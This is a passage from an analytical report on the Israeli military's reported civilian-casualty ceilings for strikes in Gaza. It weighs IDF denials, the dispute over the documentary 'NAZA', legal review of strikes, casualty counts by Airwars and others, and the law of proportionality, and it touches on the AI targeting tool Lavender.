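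The IDF's denials on this point are also narrower than they first appear. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, reproduces the seven points that the military published on 1 October 2026. In one, the military says that binding directives have never granted "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander, the figures a person in the film gave. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reported this as a denial that the military had authorized strikes using fixed numbers at all, omitting the word "automatic." That word matters because an army could let a mid-ranking officer approve up to 20 deaths, tell him to think about each strike, and truthfully say that authorization was not automatic.

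A military official told i24NEWS that the witness had probably confused a casualty threshold above which a senior officer must sign off with permission to cause that many casualties. This could well be right, but it would mean that such a threshold existed.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, from September 2026, says that the IDF sometimes sets a "formula" for how many civilian deaths per Hamas official are acceptable, but that the formula is never meant to lead to automatic approval. The newspaper names no source for this. If it is correct, the military did attach numbers to kinds of target, which is hard to reconcile with its reply to the Times that its regulations do not generally authorize an acceptable number of civilians.

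Both sides describe numerical limits on the civilian deaths an officer could approve, but they disagree about what officers did when a forecast fell below the limit. The best evidence would be a record of strikes that commanders refused as disproportionate even though the forecast was within their authority. The IDF has not published one. The Jerusalem Post reports that the air force sometimes steered missiles away after launch because civilians had unexpectedly appeared. That shows real restraint toward civilians whom nobody had forecast, but it does not show what happened when the staff expected 12 deaths and the officer was allowed to approve up to 20.

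### What the military concedes about the early war

The fullest official explanation of the changes starts with the Hamas attack. In a reply to the Times in December 2024, the IDF (2024) said that about 3,000 militants and other people from Gaza had invaded Israel while armed groups fired almost 3,000 rockets within hours, and that it had to strike thousands of targets in response. A month later it added that small units fighting at close quarters had strained the chain of command, and that this "required an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations." Some powers stayed with senior commanders, and the military kept changing the regulations after its forces had cleared Israeli territory. A senior officer told the Times that the change was made because commanders believed Israel faced an existential threat.

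This reason is strongest for the first days, when gunmen were inside Israeli towns and a local commander could not wait for a general to approve each strike. It explains less well why a mid-ranking officer needed the same authority weeks later to bomb a junior militant's home. The IDF answers that the danger continued because Hamas kept firing rockets and Israel also had to prepare for a war in the north. It also argues that Gaza is unlike any other recent battlefield because tunnels run under most of the territory and Hamas operates from homes, schools and hospitals. Hamas denies using civilians as human shields.

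The IDF says that these circumstances affect the military advantage expected from each strike. By this reasoning, a threat to the whole country can raise the value of every target in Gaza at once. Whether or not the law allows that, the argument is in tension with the claim that commanders weigh each strike individually, because it is a reason for changing a rule and would apply in the same way to thousands of strikes.

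The military also conceded that in "certain phases of the conflict" its officers often lacked the time or resources to check how many civilians were present, as the Times had reported. It said that the law does not require unfeasible measures. It did not deny that its staff sometimes estimated the number of people in a building from the evacuation rate of the whole neighborhood, though it called the criticism partial and flawed. It said its methods had been highly accurate but gave no error rates.

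The IDF's denials about the largest strikes vary in strength. It says that it never authorized an attack expected to endanger more than 100 people if the attack "only sought to eliminate a single Hamas commander," but adds that it did attack senior figures who were with other militants in important military infrastructure. So the denial might not cover the strike on Ibrahim Biari in Jabalia, since the military could count the tunnel and the fighters in it as targets too. The IDF denies the 500 figure without any such exception, saying it has never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill 500 civilians or anything close to that. The 500 figure has the weakest support of any number in the insiders' accounts, since the one witness who remembered it did not know how many people had died.

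The IDF rejects comparisons based on totals, arguing that the law sets no limit on the number or pace of lawful strikes, so a high count of bombs or deaths does not by itself prove a violation. On this view, the daily limit of 500 endangered civilians that the Times reported would have been a policy that commanders could drop without breaking the law. This is a reasonable reading, since the rules are written in terms of "an attack." It also means that a reviewer who considers one strike at a time would be applying the test the IDF thinks the law requires.

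The military has changed its rules in response to civilian deaths at least once. The United Nations said in 2025 that more than 400 Palestinians had been killed while seeking aid. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, Israel admitted that civilians had come to harm at the sites handing out aid, and said that it had revised the rules on when its soldiers may use force. The IDF now says the rules near aid sites allowed soldiers to fire only at armed operatives or at suspects who posed an immediate threat. It is unclear whether this describes the rules from before or after the amendment.

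The rules can also become much stricter than the law. In Ynet's *Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage*, from August 2026, an officer said his forces no longer acted deep inside Gaza even when they saw armed men. They reported the sighting and waited for approval, which for certain strikes had to come from the chief of staff. Armed members of Hamas would normally be lawful targets, so this restriction came from policy. It supports the IDF's claim that approval levels often have nothing to do with legality. But another officer said things had been very different only weeks earlier, so the high command could change its rules quickly when it wanted to.

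### The dispute over *NAZA*

*NAZA* premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. The next day the IDF rejected its allegations, arguing that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities and that junior soldiers could not know about national strategy. Officials had not yet seen the film, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* cites a Haaretz report that the military had therefore not decided whether to open an investigation. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, still called the film an attack on the State of Israel and spoke of legal action against the people involved. The prospect of legal action makes witnesses less likely to come forward under their own names, which would help address the military's objection that they cannot be identified.

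The IDF says the filmmakers never put their allegations to it and refused to give it a copy of the film. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the IDF based its formal response of 1 October on public reporting, the filmmakers' statements and what a representative had seen at a screening.

Its most important criticism is that the witnesses saw only part of the targeting process. The official who spoke to i24NEWS placed all of them in the first of seven stages. He or she said that a separate officer verifies the analysts' work before anyone plans a strike, that staff check the target again just before the attack, and that another unit assesses the result afterwards. An analyst in the first stage might see a high estimate of civilian deaths and never learn that planners had later reduced it by using a different weapon or newer evacuation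 data.

Zlochin (2026) develops this argument in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article for the Jewish Chronicle. He objects to Yuval Abraham's statement in an interview that intelligence officers hear babies crying in a house and "still order another strike," arguing that intelligence officers do not order strikes. He draws on a rebuttal by Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who took part in discussions of strikes during the war. He also notes that the filmmakers describe most of their witnesses as intelligence officers "working behind screens."

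The Guardian, which produced the film, replied on the day of the IDF's formal response. Zlochin reports that it rejected the description of the witnesses as junior officers from the early stages and said they included people involved in intelligence, operations and final authorization. The Guardian says it spoke to more than 100 sources for the wider investigation, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* (2026). It also says it checked the testimony against leaked classified documents and investigations of individual strikes, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026).

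Zlochin answers that the Guardian's own headlines presented *NAZA* as a film about intelligence officers. But even if most of the 24 were intelligence officers, some of the others could have authorized strikes. The public does not know how many did, or whether they are the ones who described the ceiling of 20.

The objection about stages seriously weakens testimony about particular strikes, because a witness who remembers an approval for 500 deaths may be remembering an early estimate that planners later cut. It weakens testimony about a standing rule less, because a rule only works if commanders tell their staff about it. The people who prepare a file have to know which officer can approve it, so they can know the ceiling without being present when the commander decides, although they are poor witnesses to how he used it. The Times had also reported the ceiling almost two years before the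 film, so the evidence for it does not depend on the film.

Critics also defend the estimates. Zlochin cites Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped develop the IDF's method of assessing civilian harm. She says it was designed to reduce casualties, for example by prompting planners to change the weapon, warn residents or cancel the strike. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, adds that an estimate is only one side of the proportionality calculation and so cannot show whether a strike was lawful. Both points are correct. The law requires attackers to forecast civilian harm, and an army that made no forecasts would be behaving worse.

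But a commander can use the same forecast either to look for a way to kill fewer people or to check that the total is below 20. The reported rules allowed the second use, whatever the method's designers intended.

Several other complaints concern only the film. Zlochin thinks the directors chose a Hebrew acronym as the title because it sounds like a blend of "Nazi" and "Gaza." In *The Real “NAZA”*, written for the media monitoring group HonestReporting, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses them of selectively editing remarks by Israel's president. She also says they give no case names or dates to support a claim that Israeli intelligence got cases withdrawn from the International Criminal Court. These criticisms may affect how much a viewer trusts the directors, but the targeting rules would be the same even if every criticism were fair.

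The IDF also says that the film cites no military directives and gives no dates or places for the strikes it describes. This complaint is stronger, because outsiders cannot check the strikes without those details. However, the military holds the directives and the strike records, and its own response paraphrased the directives. i24NEWS reported that by 7 December 2026 the military had still not released figures for the civilians and combatants killed in the disputed strikes, or said how often officers overrode recommendations from AI tools.

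### Lawyers who review strikes

The military's lawyers are the closest human precedent for an AI that checks the legality of each strike. The official who described the seven stages said that the lawyers are independent and can impose conditions on a plan or return it for more work. He did not mention a power to forbid a strike, and the commander makes the decision in the next stage. Shapiro reports that one of the IDF's complaints about the film *NAZA* is that it leaves out these lawyers. This complaint is fair because an analyst who never dealt with the lawyers cannot know what they stopped.

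Zlochin writes that the military deployed around 100 lawyers within hours of the 7 October attacks to review proposed strikes, but he does not say where the number comes from. If it is right, then at the early rate of more than 400 targets a day, each lawyer would have had about four targets, or almost three hours per target in a 12-hour shift. The actual time would have been shorter, because lawyers also had to handle other questions and review proposals that never became strikes. They could still have spent far more than the 20 seconds B. described on each strike, so the pace of the bombing alone does not prove that legal review was a formality.

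It is less certain that lawyers reviewed every strike after October 2023. Merriam's account of lawyers reviewing each target dates from before the war. *Correspondents’ Reports* (2013) cites the Israeli foreign ministry's account that, in an earlier Gaza operation, commanders at various levels received continuing legal advice, including on targeting. The Jerusalem Post reports that legal officers took part in targeting decisions in the present war, but this does not establish that they reviewed every strike. In its 2024 and 2025 statements, the IDF makes the commander responsible for judging proportionality and does not say that a lawyer must examine each strike.

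This matters most for the strike cells, which could reportedly approve attacks up to the ceiling of 20 on their own. Nobody has said publicly whether a lawyer sat in the cell or was on call, or whether the cell just applied limits that lawyers had seen in advance. In the last case, no lawyer would have reviewed those strikes separately.

It is also unknown what information the lawyers received. If strike files did not record whether a finding came from AI, as was the case with the intelligence reports that the Washington Post described, a lawyer could not have known that a man's name came from Lavender, what his score was, or that someone had lowered the threshold that morning. The IDF has not said how many plans its lawyers sent back or how often commanders overruled them.

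### Lawyers and the rules themselves

Lawyers helped write standing rules before the war. In an explanation related to the 2018 and 2019 Gaza border protests, the IDF (2022) says that it drafts and updates its standard operating procedures in coordination with legal authorities, and that senior officers on the General Staff then approve them. The procedures set out what force soldiers may use in each area, and the IDF says they never permit more than the law does.

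Outsiders have challenged such rules too. In April 2018, Israeli and Palestinian organizations asked Israel's Supreme Court to review the procedures for the border area. The *Summary of the Government of Israel's Submissions to the Israeli Supreme Court* lists the respondents as the chief of staff and the Military Advocate General, who heads the military's legal service. The court reviewed the procedures themselves and rejected the petitions the following month. But the case concerned soldiers facing crowds at a fence, and no court is known to have examined the civilian-harm ceilings reported from October 2023.

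If the military followed its usual process that month, its lawyers saw the new regulations. A.'s remark about the international law department's "sweeping approval" also suggests that they did. The IDF calls the adjustment immediate, so the lawyers may have had very little time. Their advice is not public, but they could have accepted a threshold of 20 assuming that every commander would still weigh each strike. That would be consistent with both A.'s memory and the IDF's denial. The rule's safety would then have depended on commanders making that judgment, which according to A. nobody did in practice.

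It would also have put the lawyers who reviewed individual strikes in a difficult position. A junior legal adviser who thought that 15 deaths were too many for one ordinary fighter would have been questioning a number that his own department had cleared. Craig Jones, a geographer who interviewed American and Israeli military lawyers for his book *The War Lawyers* (2020), argues that legal advice can enable military violence as well as restrain it. Lawyers who help plan an attack tend to look for a lawful way to carry it out. That can save lives if it leads to a smaller bomb, but it gives them little reason to ask whether the military should make that kind of attack.

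The checks that follow a strike have a similar limit. The IDF says that it has reviewed hundreds of incidents in this war and that soldiers must report violations they witness. Its statements refer to "exceptional incidents" and to suspected offenses by individual soldiers. If the staff forecast 18 deaths under a threshold of 20, and 18 people died, the forecast would be right and nobody would have exceeded their authority, so an investigator looking for exceptional incidents might never examine the strike. The change to the rules at aid sites shows that a review can lead to a new rule, but in that case the harm had become public and Israel had acknowledged it.

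Some evidence suggests that Israeli military lawyers were worried about more than isolated mistakes. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing former US officials, that the United States had gathered intelligence in 2024 that these lawyers had warned of evidence that could support war crimes charges over the campaign in Gaza. This suggests that they had doubts that Israel did not express in public. The former officials did not say which incidents had caused the concern. The lawyers may have been warning about the standing rules, particular strikes or something other than air strikes, and it is not known whether any of them had reviewed strikes themselves.

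## What strike and casualty records show

The Israeli military has not published its records of individual strikes, so outsiders have counted what they can from its announcements, local reports of deaths and lists of the dead. Insiders reported that on 7 October 2023 mid-ranking officers gained the power to risk many more civilian lives. If so, strikes with high death tolls should have become more common after that date. Such a shift would be evidence of that change, but it would not prove that any one strike was unlawful, because the people counting usually do not know what the target was or what the attackers expected to gain.

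### Expected deaths and actual deaths

The legal test depends on how many civilian deaths the attacker expected, but researchers can only count the deaths that followed. The two numbers may differ because, for example, relatives moved in that morning, a bomb failed, or a tunnel collapsed under the house next door.

For two large strikes, there are both insider accounts of how many deaths the army approved or expected and counts of how many civilians died. Insiders said the army approved about 300 deaths to kill the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal on 17 October 2023. According to Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, a December 2024 report on the first weeks of the war, 92 civilians died in the Bureij refugee camp that day, almost certainly in the same attack. For the Jabalia strike of 31 October, a participant said the army expected 250 to 300 deaths, which the army disputes, and Airwars counted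 126 to 143 civilian deaths. Rescuers may not have found all the bodies. Still, someone who had only the death counts would have guessed that commanders accepted a third to a half as many deaths as the insiders described.

Forecasts can also be too low, so death counts alone can't be used to tell a permissive ceiling from a bad forecasting method. In a hypothetical case, if officers kept strictly to a ceiling of five but their software missed two of every three people in a house, some of their strikes would kill 15 people. So would some strikes by an army with accurate forecasts and a ceiling of 15.

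### What Airwars counted

Airwars records an incident when sources allege that an explosive weapon killed or injured civilians at a particular time and place. Its researchers collect local-language reports, photographs and social media posts, work out the location and review each incident several times. Many victims' names come from family Facebook pages or writing on body bags. Airwars presumes that each person killed was a civilian unless it finds evidence otherwise, such as a uniform, a militant group's flag on the coffin or an announcement by the group. It does not treat the attacker's word alone as proof.

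From these records, The New York Times reported that 136 strikes in the first 25 days of the war, from 7 to 31 October 2023, each killed at least 15 people. The newspaper said this was almost five times the number Airwars had documented in any comparable period anywhere in the world since its records began in 2014.

Airwars' own report covers 606 incidents from the same 25 days. At least 5,139 civilians died in these incidents, 195 of which killed at least ten civilians each, including 65 that killed at least 20. The deadliest month Airwars had previously recorded was March 2017 in Iraq, when a US-led coalition was fighting for Mosul. That month, 46 incidents killed at least ten civilians each, including 26 that killed at least 20.

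Much of that difference comes from the number of strikes. More than a third of the lethal incidents in Gaza killed at least ten civilians, and Airwars gives a share of just under a third for Mosul. However, Airwars also counts 46 such incidents among 85 lethal ones in Mosul that month, which would put the share above half. A lethal strike in Gaza was therefore not clearly more likely to kill at least ten civilians than one in Mosul.

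An army that expects no civilian deaths and one that accepts 20 can leave similar death counts, so similar counts do not mean that the two militaries had similar rules. Larry Lewis, a former State Department adviser on civilian harm, writes in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that the few high-casualty strikes in Mosul and Raqqa were unintentional. In one case, Islamic State had hidden civilians in the basement of a building it baited the Americans into attacking.

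Earlier wars in Gaza make a better comparison because the attacker and the place are the same. By 11 November 2023, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 in the whole 2014 war, according to UN data in +972 Magazine. That was an almost sixteenfold increase, while total deaths rose about fivefold, from the 2,251 in OCHA's *Key figures on the 2014 hostilities*, a UN summary, to 11,078. Airwars found that a civilian who died alongside relatives in October 2023 typically died with 14 of them, up from eight in May 2021.

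We would expect this if the army had begun to accept killing whole families in order to kill one man at home. But Airwars notes that extended families had gathered in whichever building they thought safest, so a bomb could have killed more people than before even if the rules had not changed. Some families also lost members in several strikes.

Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a charity that records harm from explosive weapons, reported a similar change on ReliefWeb. It found an average of 10.1 civilian deaths per harmful airstrike in October 2023, far more than in earlier Israeli campaigns. AOAV relies on English-language media, which miss more of the small strikes as a war grows, and this pushes the average up.

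The pace of bombing, the use of warnings and the choice of bombs all changed in the same few days as the ceiling, so comparing casualties before and after cannot isolate the ceiling's effect. Later changes might allow a sharper test, because the officer B. remembered the ceiling for junior militants falling from 15 to five after the first week and then rising again. Airwars dates every incident, so researchers could look for a matching dip in casualties, although B. gave no exact dates.

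A ceiling of 20 might also produce a cluster of strikes just below it. Combining the Times and Airwars figures gives 59 strikes that killed 10 to 14 people and 71 that killed 15 to 19, whereas the number of strikes would normally fall as the death toll rises. This is only weak evidence of a cluster, because the two sets of figures may come from different versions of the archive, and forecasts as crude as the insiders described would blur any cluster.

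Airwars found public evidence of a dead militant in only 26 of the 606 incidents. In the others, the army may have missed its target, targeted the building itself, relied on bad intelligence or killed a militant whom nobody publicly identified. At least 522 civilians died in the 26 incidents, an average of 20 each. The Bureij and Jabalia strikes appear to account for 218 of those deaths, and the average without them is about 13, so the match between the overall average and the reported ceiling is probably a coincidence.

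### The pace of the bombing

The Israeli military counted 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, and The Jerusalem Post reported the same total. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the daily average over the first four months was more than twice that of the 50-day war in 2014. The bombing was heaviest at the start, so the pace in the first 35 days was probably more than three times that of 2014. In the eleven-day war of May 2021, Israel struck about 1,500 targets, or 136 a day.

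These are rough comparisons because the military does not define "target." Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) explains that one target may take several strikes, and one strike may use several bombs. The pace shows how often officers were applying the rules, but not how many civilian casualties the rules let them accept. Even if that limit stays the same, an army that bombs three times as often will carry out more mass-casualty strikes.

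Very deadly strikes were rare relative to the number of targets. Israel announced on 1 November 2023 that it had struck 11,000 targets, and the 136 strikes that killed at least 15 people are equal to little more than 1 percent of that number. Half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets," meaning high-rises and public buildings, and some of these may have been empty. A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths therefore probably made no difference to most strikes. But the 65 incidents that killed at least 20 civilians account for 42 percent of the civilian deaths Airwars counted. A reviewer who sampled strikes at random could easily miss the ones that did the most harm.

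The officer E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the overall pace of strikes did not fall sharply after the second week. The military reported about 540 targets a day in the first five days. Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* gives a total of 25,000 after just over two months, or roughly 400 a day. E. could still be right, because the totals do not separate strikes on homes from strikes supporting ground troops, and the army may have shifted from the first to the second.

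Lewis estimated how many civilians died per 100 attacks in Gaza. He started with the 29,200 deaths reported by 20 February 2024, subtracted the 12,000 fighters Israel said it had killed and about 1,800 deaths that would have happened anyway, and divided the rest by 29,000 airstrikes. This gave at least 54 civilian deaths per 100 strikes. His rate for the American-led battle for Raqqa in Syria was 1.7 using Pentagon figures, or 7 using an Airwars estimate.

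The gap is probably smaller than eightfold. Breaking Defense describes the 29,000 as targets, so there may have been more strikes than Lewis assumed. Airwars' later report raises its count for Raqqa to 1,600 civilian deaths, even without disputed cases. That would bring the Raqqa rate to about 15 deaths per 100 strikes, though artillery caused some of those deaths. Gaza's rate would still be more than three times as high.

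### The death toll

Gaza's Health Ministry has put the death toll at 74,812, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) by WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. The ministry belongs to the Hamas-run government and does not separate civilians from combatants, but its detailed records are generally regarded as reliable, according to NPR's *Over 1,000 people killed during Gaza ceasefire, Palestinian authorities say* (2026). To test the records, Airwars independently collected the names of nearly 3,000 civilians killed in the first 17 days of the war, and 75 percent of those names were on the ministry's list.

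Israel spent much of the war disputing the Gaza health ministry's figures. In January 2026, Israeli media, citing senior military officials, reported that the military now accepted a toll of about 70,000 (Reuters, 2026). A military spokesman then said the reports did not "reflect official data," according to *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (The New Arab, 2026), but he gave no other figure. The ministry's total leaves out people still under the rubble. It also leaves out those who died of war-related illness, according to *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* (Camino Gonzalez, 2026). A January 2025 study in The Lancet estimated that the true toll was about 40 percent higher. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, argues that the ministry manipulated its data, but calls its own reconstruction of the casualties speculative.

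A total like this reveals little about a standing rule because it combines air strikes with shelling and gunfire and covers periods when different rules applied. Changes over time are more useful. Stone and Rose find that women and children made up a falling share of the dead as the war went on, which would fit tighter rules but also a shift from bombing homes to fighting on the ground. The trend may not have lasted. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) cites data from the conflict monitor ACLED on the offensive that began in March 2025.

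Oded Hen, a doctoral student in philosophy, argues in *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that no ratio for a whole war can establish that Israel broke the law. The IDF argues much the same. Hen also says that reclassifying a modest number of men as fighters can change the ratio a great deal. He is right that such a ratio cannot establish that a particular attack was unlawful. But he accepts that totals can reveal patterns that deserve investigation. A standing rule is likely to produce such patterns because it governs many attacks at once.

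### The database of dead fighters

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence database. The database lists 47,653 people whom the military considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900.

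The Health Ministry's toll at the time was 53,000. The journalists divided 8,900 by that toll, got 17 percent, and treated the other 83 percent as civilians. Counting only the certain fighter deaths raises the civilian share to 86 percent.

*How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (Mohr, 2025) reports objections from Salo Aizenberg of the media monitoring group HonestReporting. Aizenberg says the ministry's total includes natural deaths and people killed by Hamas. He also says the database leaves out the groups' political officials, members of smaller armed groups, wartime recruits and fighters whose bodies nobody identified. The Forward calls the 83 percent claim highly questionable.

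The most serious objection concerns unidentified fighters. The ministry's total includes every death it recorded, but the database includes only fighters whom intelligence staff could name, so the calculation counts every unnamed fighter as a civilian. The journalists' sources said the true number of dead fighters was probably higher. The objection about political officials is weaker, because holding political office does not by itself make someone a fighter. The civilian share could be higher than 83 percent if the ministry has missed many civilian deaths.

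Only a very large undercount of fighters would overturn the general finding that most of the dead were civilians. If Israel had killed 20,000 fighters, as its chief of staff said in January 2025, civilians would still make up about 62 percent of the 53,000 dead. The split would be even only if the database were missing about 17,600 dead fighters, twice as many as it contains. ACLED found a similar gap in the military's public statements for the first year of the war, when Israel claimed to have killed 17,000 militants but its more detailed reports accounted for only about 8,500.

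The military confirmed that the database exists. Its first reply to the journalists did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without providing other figures.

Roughly five other people died for every fighter the database records as dead. A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths per strike could produce that ratio, but so could a ceiling of five, or ground fighting in a crowded city. The dead fighters' ranks are more informative, because the military believed that only 100 to 300 of the 8,900 were senior, which would make at least 96 percent junior. That fits the insiders' account that the army had begun targeting every member of Hamas's armed wing, although junior fighters make up most of the dead in any war.

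The military could also use the database to check Lavender. Sources said the database's 47,653 names came from documents the army had obtained from the armed groups. Comparing them with the 37,000 people Lavender once marked would test the system on far more names than the several hundred in the original check. The journalists obtained only the totals, so nobody outside the military can make that comparison.

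## Legal analysis of the reported rules

The insiders and the Israeli military disagree about what the rules were, and the casualty records are consistent with more than one version. Lawyers can still analyze the rules by assuming that the insiders described them correctly. On that assumption, officers could approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians for one junior militant, a score above a cut-off was enough to mark a man for attack, and the army preferred to bomb him at home. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) similarly uses the press accounts of Lavender as an illustration without claiming that they are accurate.

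### Two readings of the ceiling

The laws of war do not prohibit a general from telling officers how many expected civilian deaths they may approve without asking him. Such a rule can be lawful even at a high number if officers treat the number as a limit on their authority and still weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage of each strike. If they treat it as permission to approve any strike under the limit, nobody makes that comparison.

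Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, argues that no predetermined number of civilian deaths can settle whether an attack is proportionate, because the law compares those deaths with the military advantage. She regards the comparison as subjective and cites Yoram Dinstein, a scholar of the laws of war, who wrote that military advantage and civilian deaths cannot be measured on a common scale. Marco Sassòli, another scholar she cites, thinks the test depends on an objective assessment of facts, and some writers believe it could be built into software. But such software would still need the expected advantage as an input, which a bare ceiling omits, so the ceiling fails as a test of proportionality on either view.

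Some strikes approved under a permissive casualty ceiling may still have been lawful. In the Galić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An officer who never thought about proportionality could pass that test by luck, for example if the target was a rocket crew about to fire and the forecast was one civilian death. The rule is unlawful because it also lets him approve strikes that fail the test.

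Israel's Supreme Court has required an individual assessment since 2006. In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, known as HCJ 769/02 or the targeted killings judgment, human rights groups asked the court to forbid the army's policy of killing suspected militants. The court declined to rule the whole policy lawful or unlawful. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, held that the army had to examine each killing separately, and he set four conditions:

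- The army needs well-founded information about the person, and must verify it carefully if there is doubt.
- It may not kill him if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest.
- It must investigate thoroughly and independently afterwards.
- The expected harm to other civilians must be proportionate.

To illustrate the last condition, Barak said soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from his porch even if they hit an innocent neighbor, but may not bomb the building from the air if that would harm scores of residents and passersby. He left the cases in between to be decided one by one.

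The judgment is compatible with a casualty ceiling that determines who approves a strike, but not with one that replaces weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Some of its other conditions are harder to apply to October 2023. Arrest was often realistic in the West Bank, where Israeli forces could reach most suspects, but much less so in Gaza before the ground invasion. Barak also treated militants as civilians who lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, whereas the IDF now treats members of Hamas's armed wing as lawful targets based on membership alone. This difference doesn't affect the proportionality condition, which protects bystanders, because they are civilians on both views.

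### The American cut-off value

The IDF says that Western militaries use thresholds like its own. The best-known example is the American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value," the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a superior for approval. The term was in use by 2011, but the practice is older. In a December 2003 report on the invasion of Iraq, Human Rights Watch wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to personally authorize any target estimated to cause more than 30 civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, a former defense intelligence analyst, said in an interview quoted by Business Insider that a strike on Saddam Hussein could kill up to 29 people without being a problem, but that at 30 the planners had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush.

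The American number was higher than the Israeli one, which helps the IDF's case. However, a senior official told Human Rights Watch that the list of targets with high estimates had only 24 to 28 entries, all directly related to the command of Iraqi forces. Staff briefed the list up to Bush, and the United States hit 20 of the targets. In Gaza, the reported ceiling covered ordinary fighters, and mid-ranking officers could use it repeatedly.

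In 2021 Defense Daily described how the American numbers arose. Peter Gersten, the officer who gave the figures for low-level commanders and Osama bin Laden, was running a Predator drone cell on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. His team watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walk to his car. A military lawyer in Florida refused to allow a strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. If the limit was six and four people were present, a commander could strike, and the lawyers, in Gersten's words, "could be told to stand down."

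Gersten's account weakens the claim that such numbers only determine who must approve a strike, because he remembers the limit he worked under as a way to end a legal argument. He does not think it worked well, since a number is fixed in advance, without regard to the confusion and speed of combat. Having to ask a superior was not always much of a check either. Gersten said that whenever he asked General Lloyd Austin for permission to exceed the limit, Austin told him to do what he thought best. Business Insider, citing a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, reports that officials almost always approved the deadliest strikes on high-value targets.

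The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. Objectors included people who worked on civilian protection. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the number forced commanders to discuss civilian casualties at all, and Chris Woods of Airwars saw strong evidence that a lower number led to fewer civilian deaths. These are the best arguments for having a ceiling, but they support setting it low.

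The best defense of a higher number comes from David Deptula, a retired American general, in the same article. He said the limit of zero in the campaign against Islamic State went far beyond what international law requires, prolonged the war, and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. He is right that the law does not require zero. The American limit was a policy, so an Israeli ceiling is not unlawful just because it was higher. The United States also changed its numbers to suit its strategy. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) linked a greater tolerance for civilian deaths to a new focus on recapturing Ramadi and pressuring Raqqa.

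### What killing one junior militant achieves

Whether 15 or 20 civilian deaths are excessive depends on the expected military advantage. A junior militant may belong to a rocket crew or fire on advancing troops the following week, and an army can hardly defeat an armed group without killing or capturing its ordinary members. According to Andersin, the more widely accepted view is that commanders should consider the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The army's lawyers could therefore argue that each militant's death contributed to the destruction of Hamas's armed wing.

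That argument stretches the word "attack" from one coordinated operation, such as a raid by several aircraft on a base, to months of bombing. The lawyers would then also have to count all the civilians who died in those months. For a single strike, the advantage must be "concrete and direct," and it varies a great deal from one man to another. Yet the insiders said the ceiling was the same for someone who assembles rockets, whose death may save lives within days, as for someone who guards a storeroom, whose death may change nothing.

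The choice of weapons is evidence of how much military value officers saw in these men. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* quotes an intelligence officer who called them "garbage targets," on whom the army did not want to use expensive bombs. Commanders who thought a man was not worth a guided bomb will struggle to argue that killing him was worth the lives of 15 or 20 civilians. They could reply that they needed the guided bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. That is a genuine military reason to save the bombs, but not to carry out the strike, since calling it off would also have saved them.

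American practice offers a rough comparison. Gersten's figure for bin Laden was 30 civilian deaths, so the reported ceiling of 20 for an unranked Hamas fighter was two-thirds of what American commanders would accept for the man behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Neither number is a legal limit, but the proportionality test depends on what a reasonable commander would think, and the practice of other professional militaries is some evidence of that.

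The advantage also depends on the chance of killing the right man. Human Rights Watch found that the United States launched 50 air strikes at Iraqi leaders in 2003 and killed none of them, while four of the strikes killed 42 civilians. The leaders were far more important than a junior militant, but a commander who knew about dozens of failures could not have expected much advantage from the next strike.

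If Lavender was right about nine men in ten, and the tracking software was right nine times in ten when it reported a man at home, about 81 percent of strikes would hit a house with a real militant inside, assuming the two kinds of error were independent. The other 19 percent would kill civilians without killing the intended militant. An officer who weighs each strike can allow for this risk, but a fixed ceiling on civilian deaths stays the same however weak the evidence is.

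### The identification threshold

Wolf divides the use of a system like Lavender into stages. Commanders first decide which class of people they may lawfully attack. They then choose a method for finding members of that class and the features that will count as signs of membership. Software and its operators sort individuals. Finally, someone must establish that the person at a given location is the person on the list.

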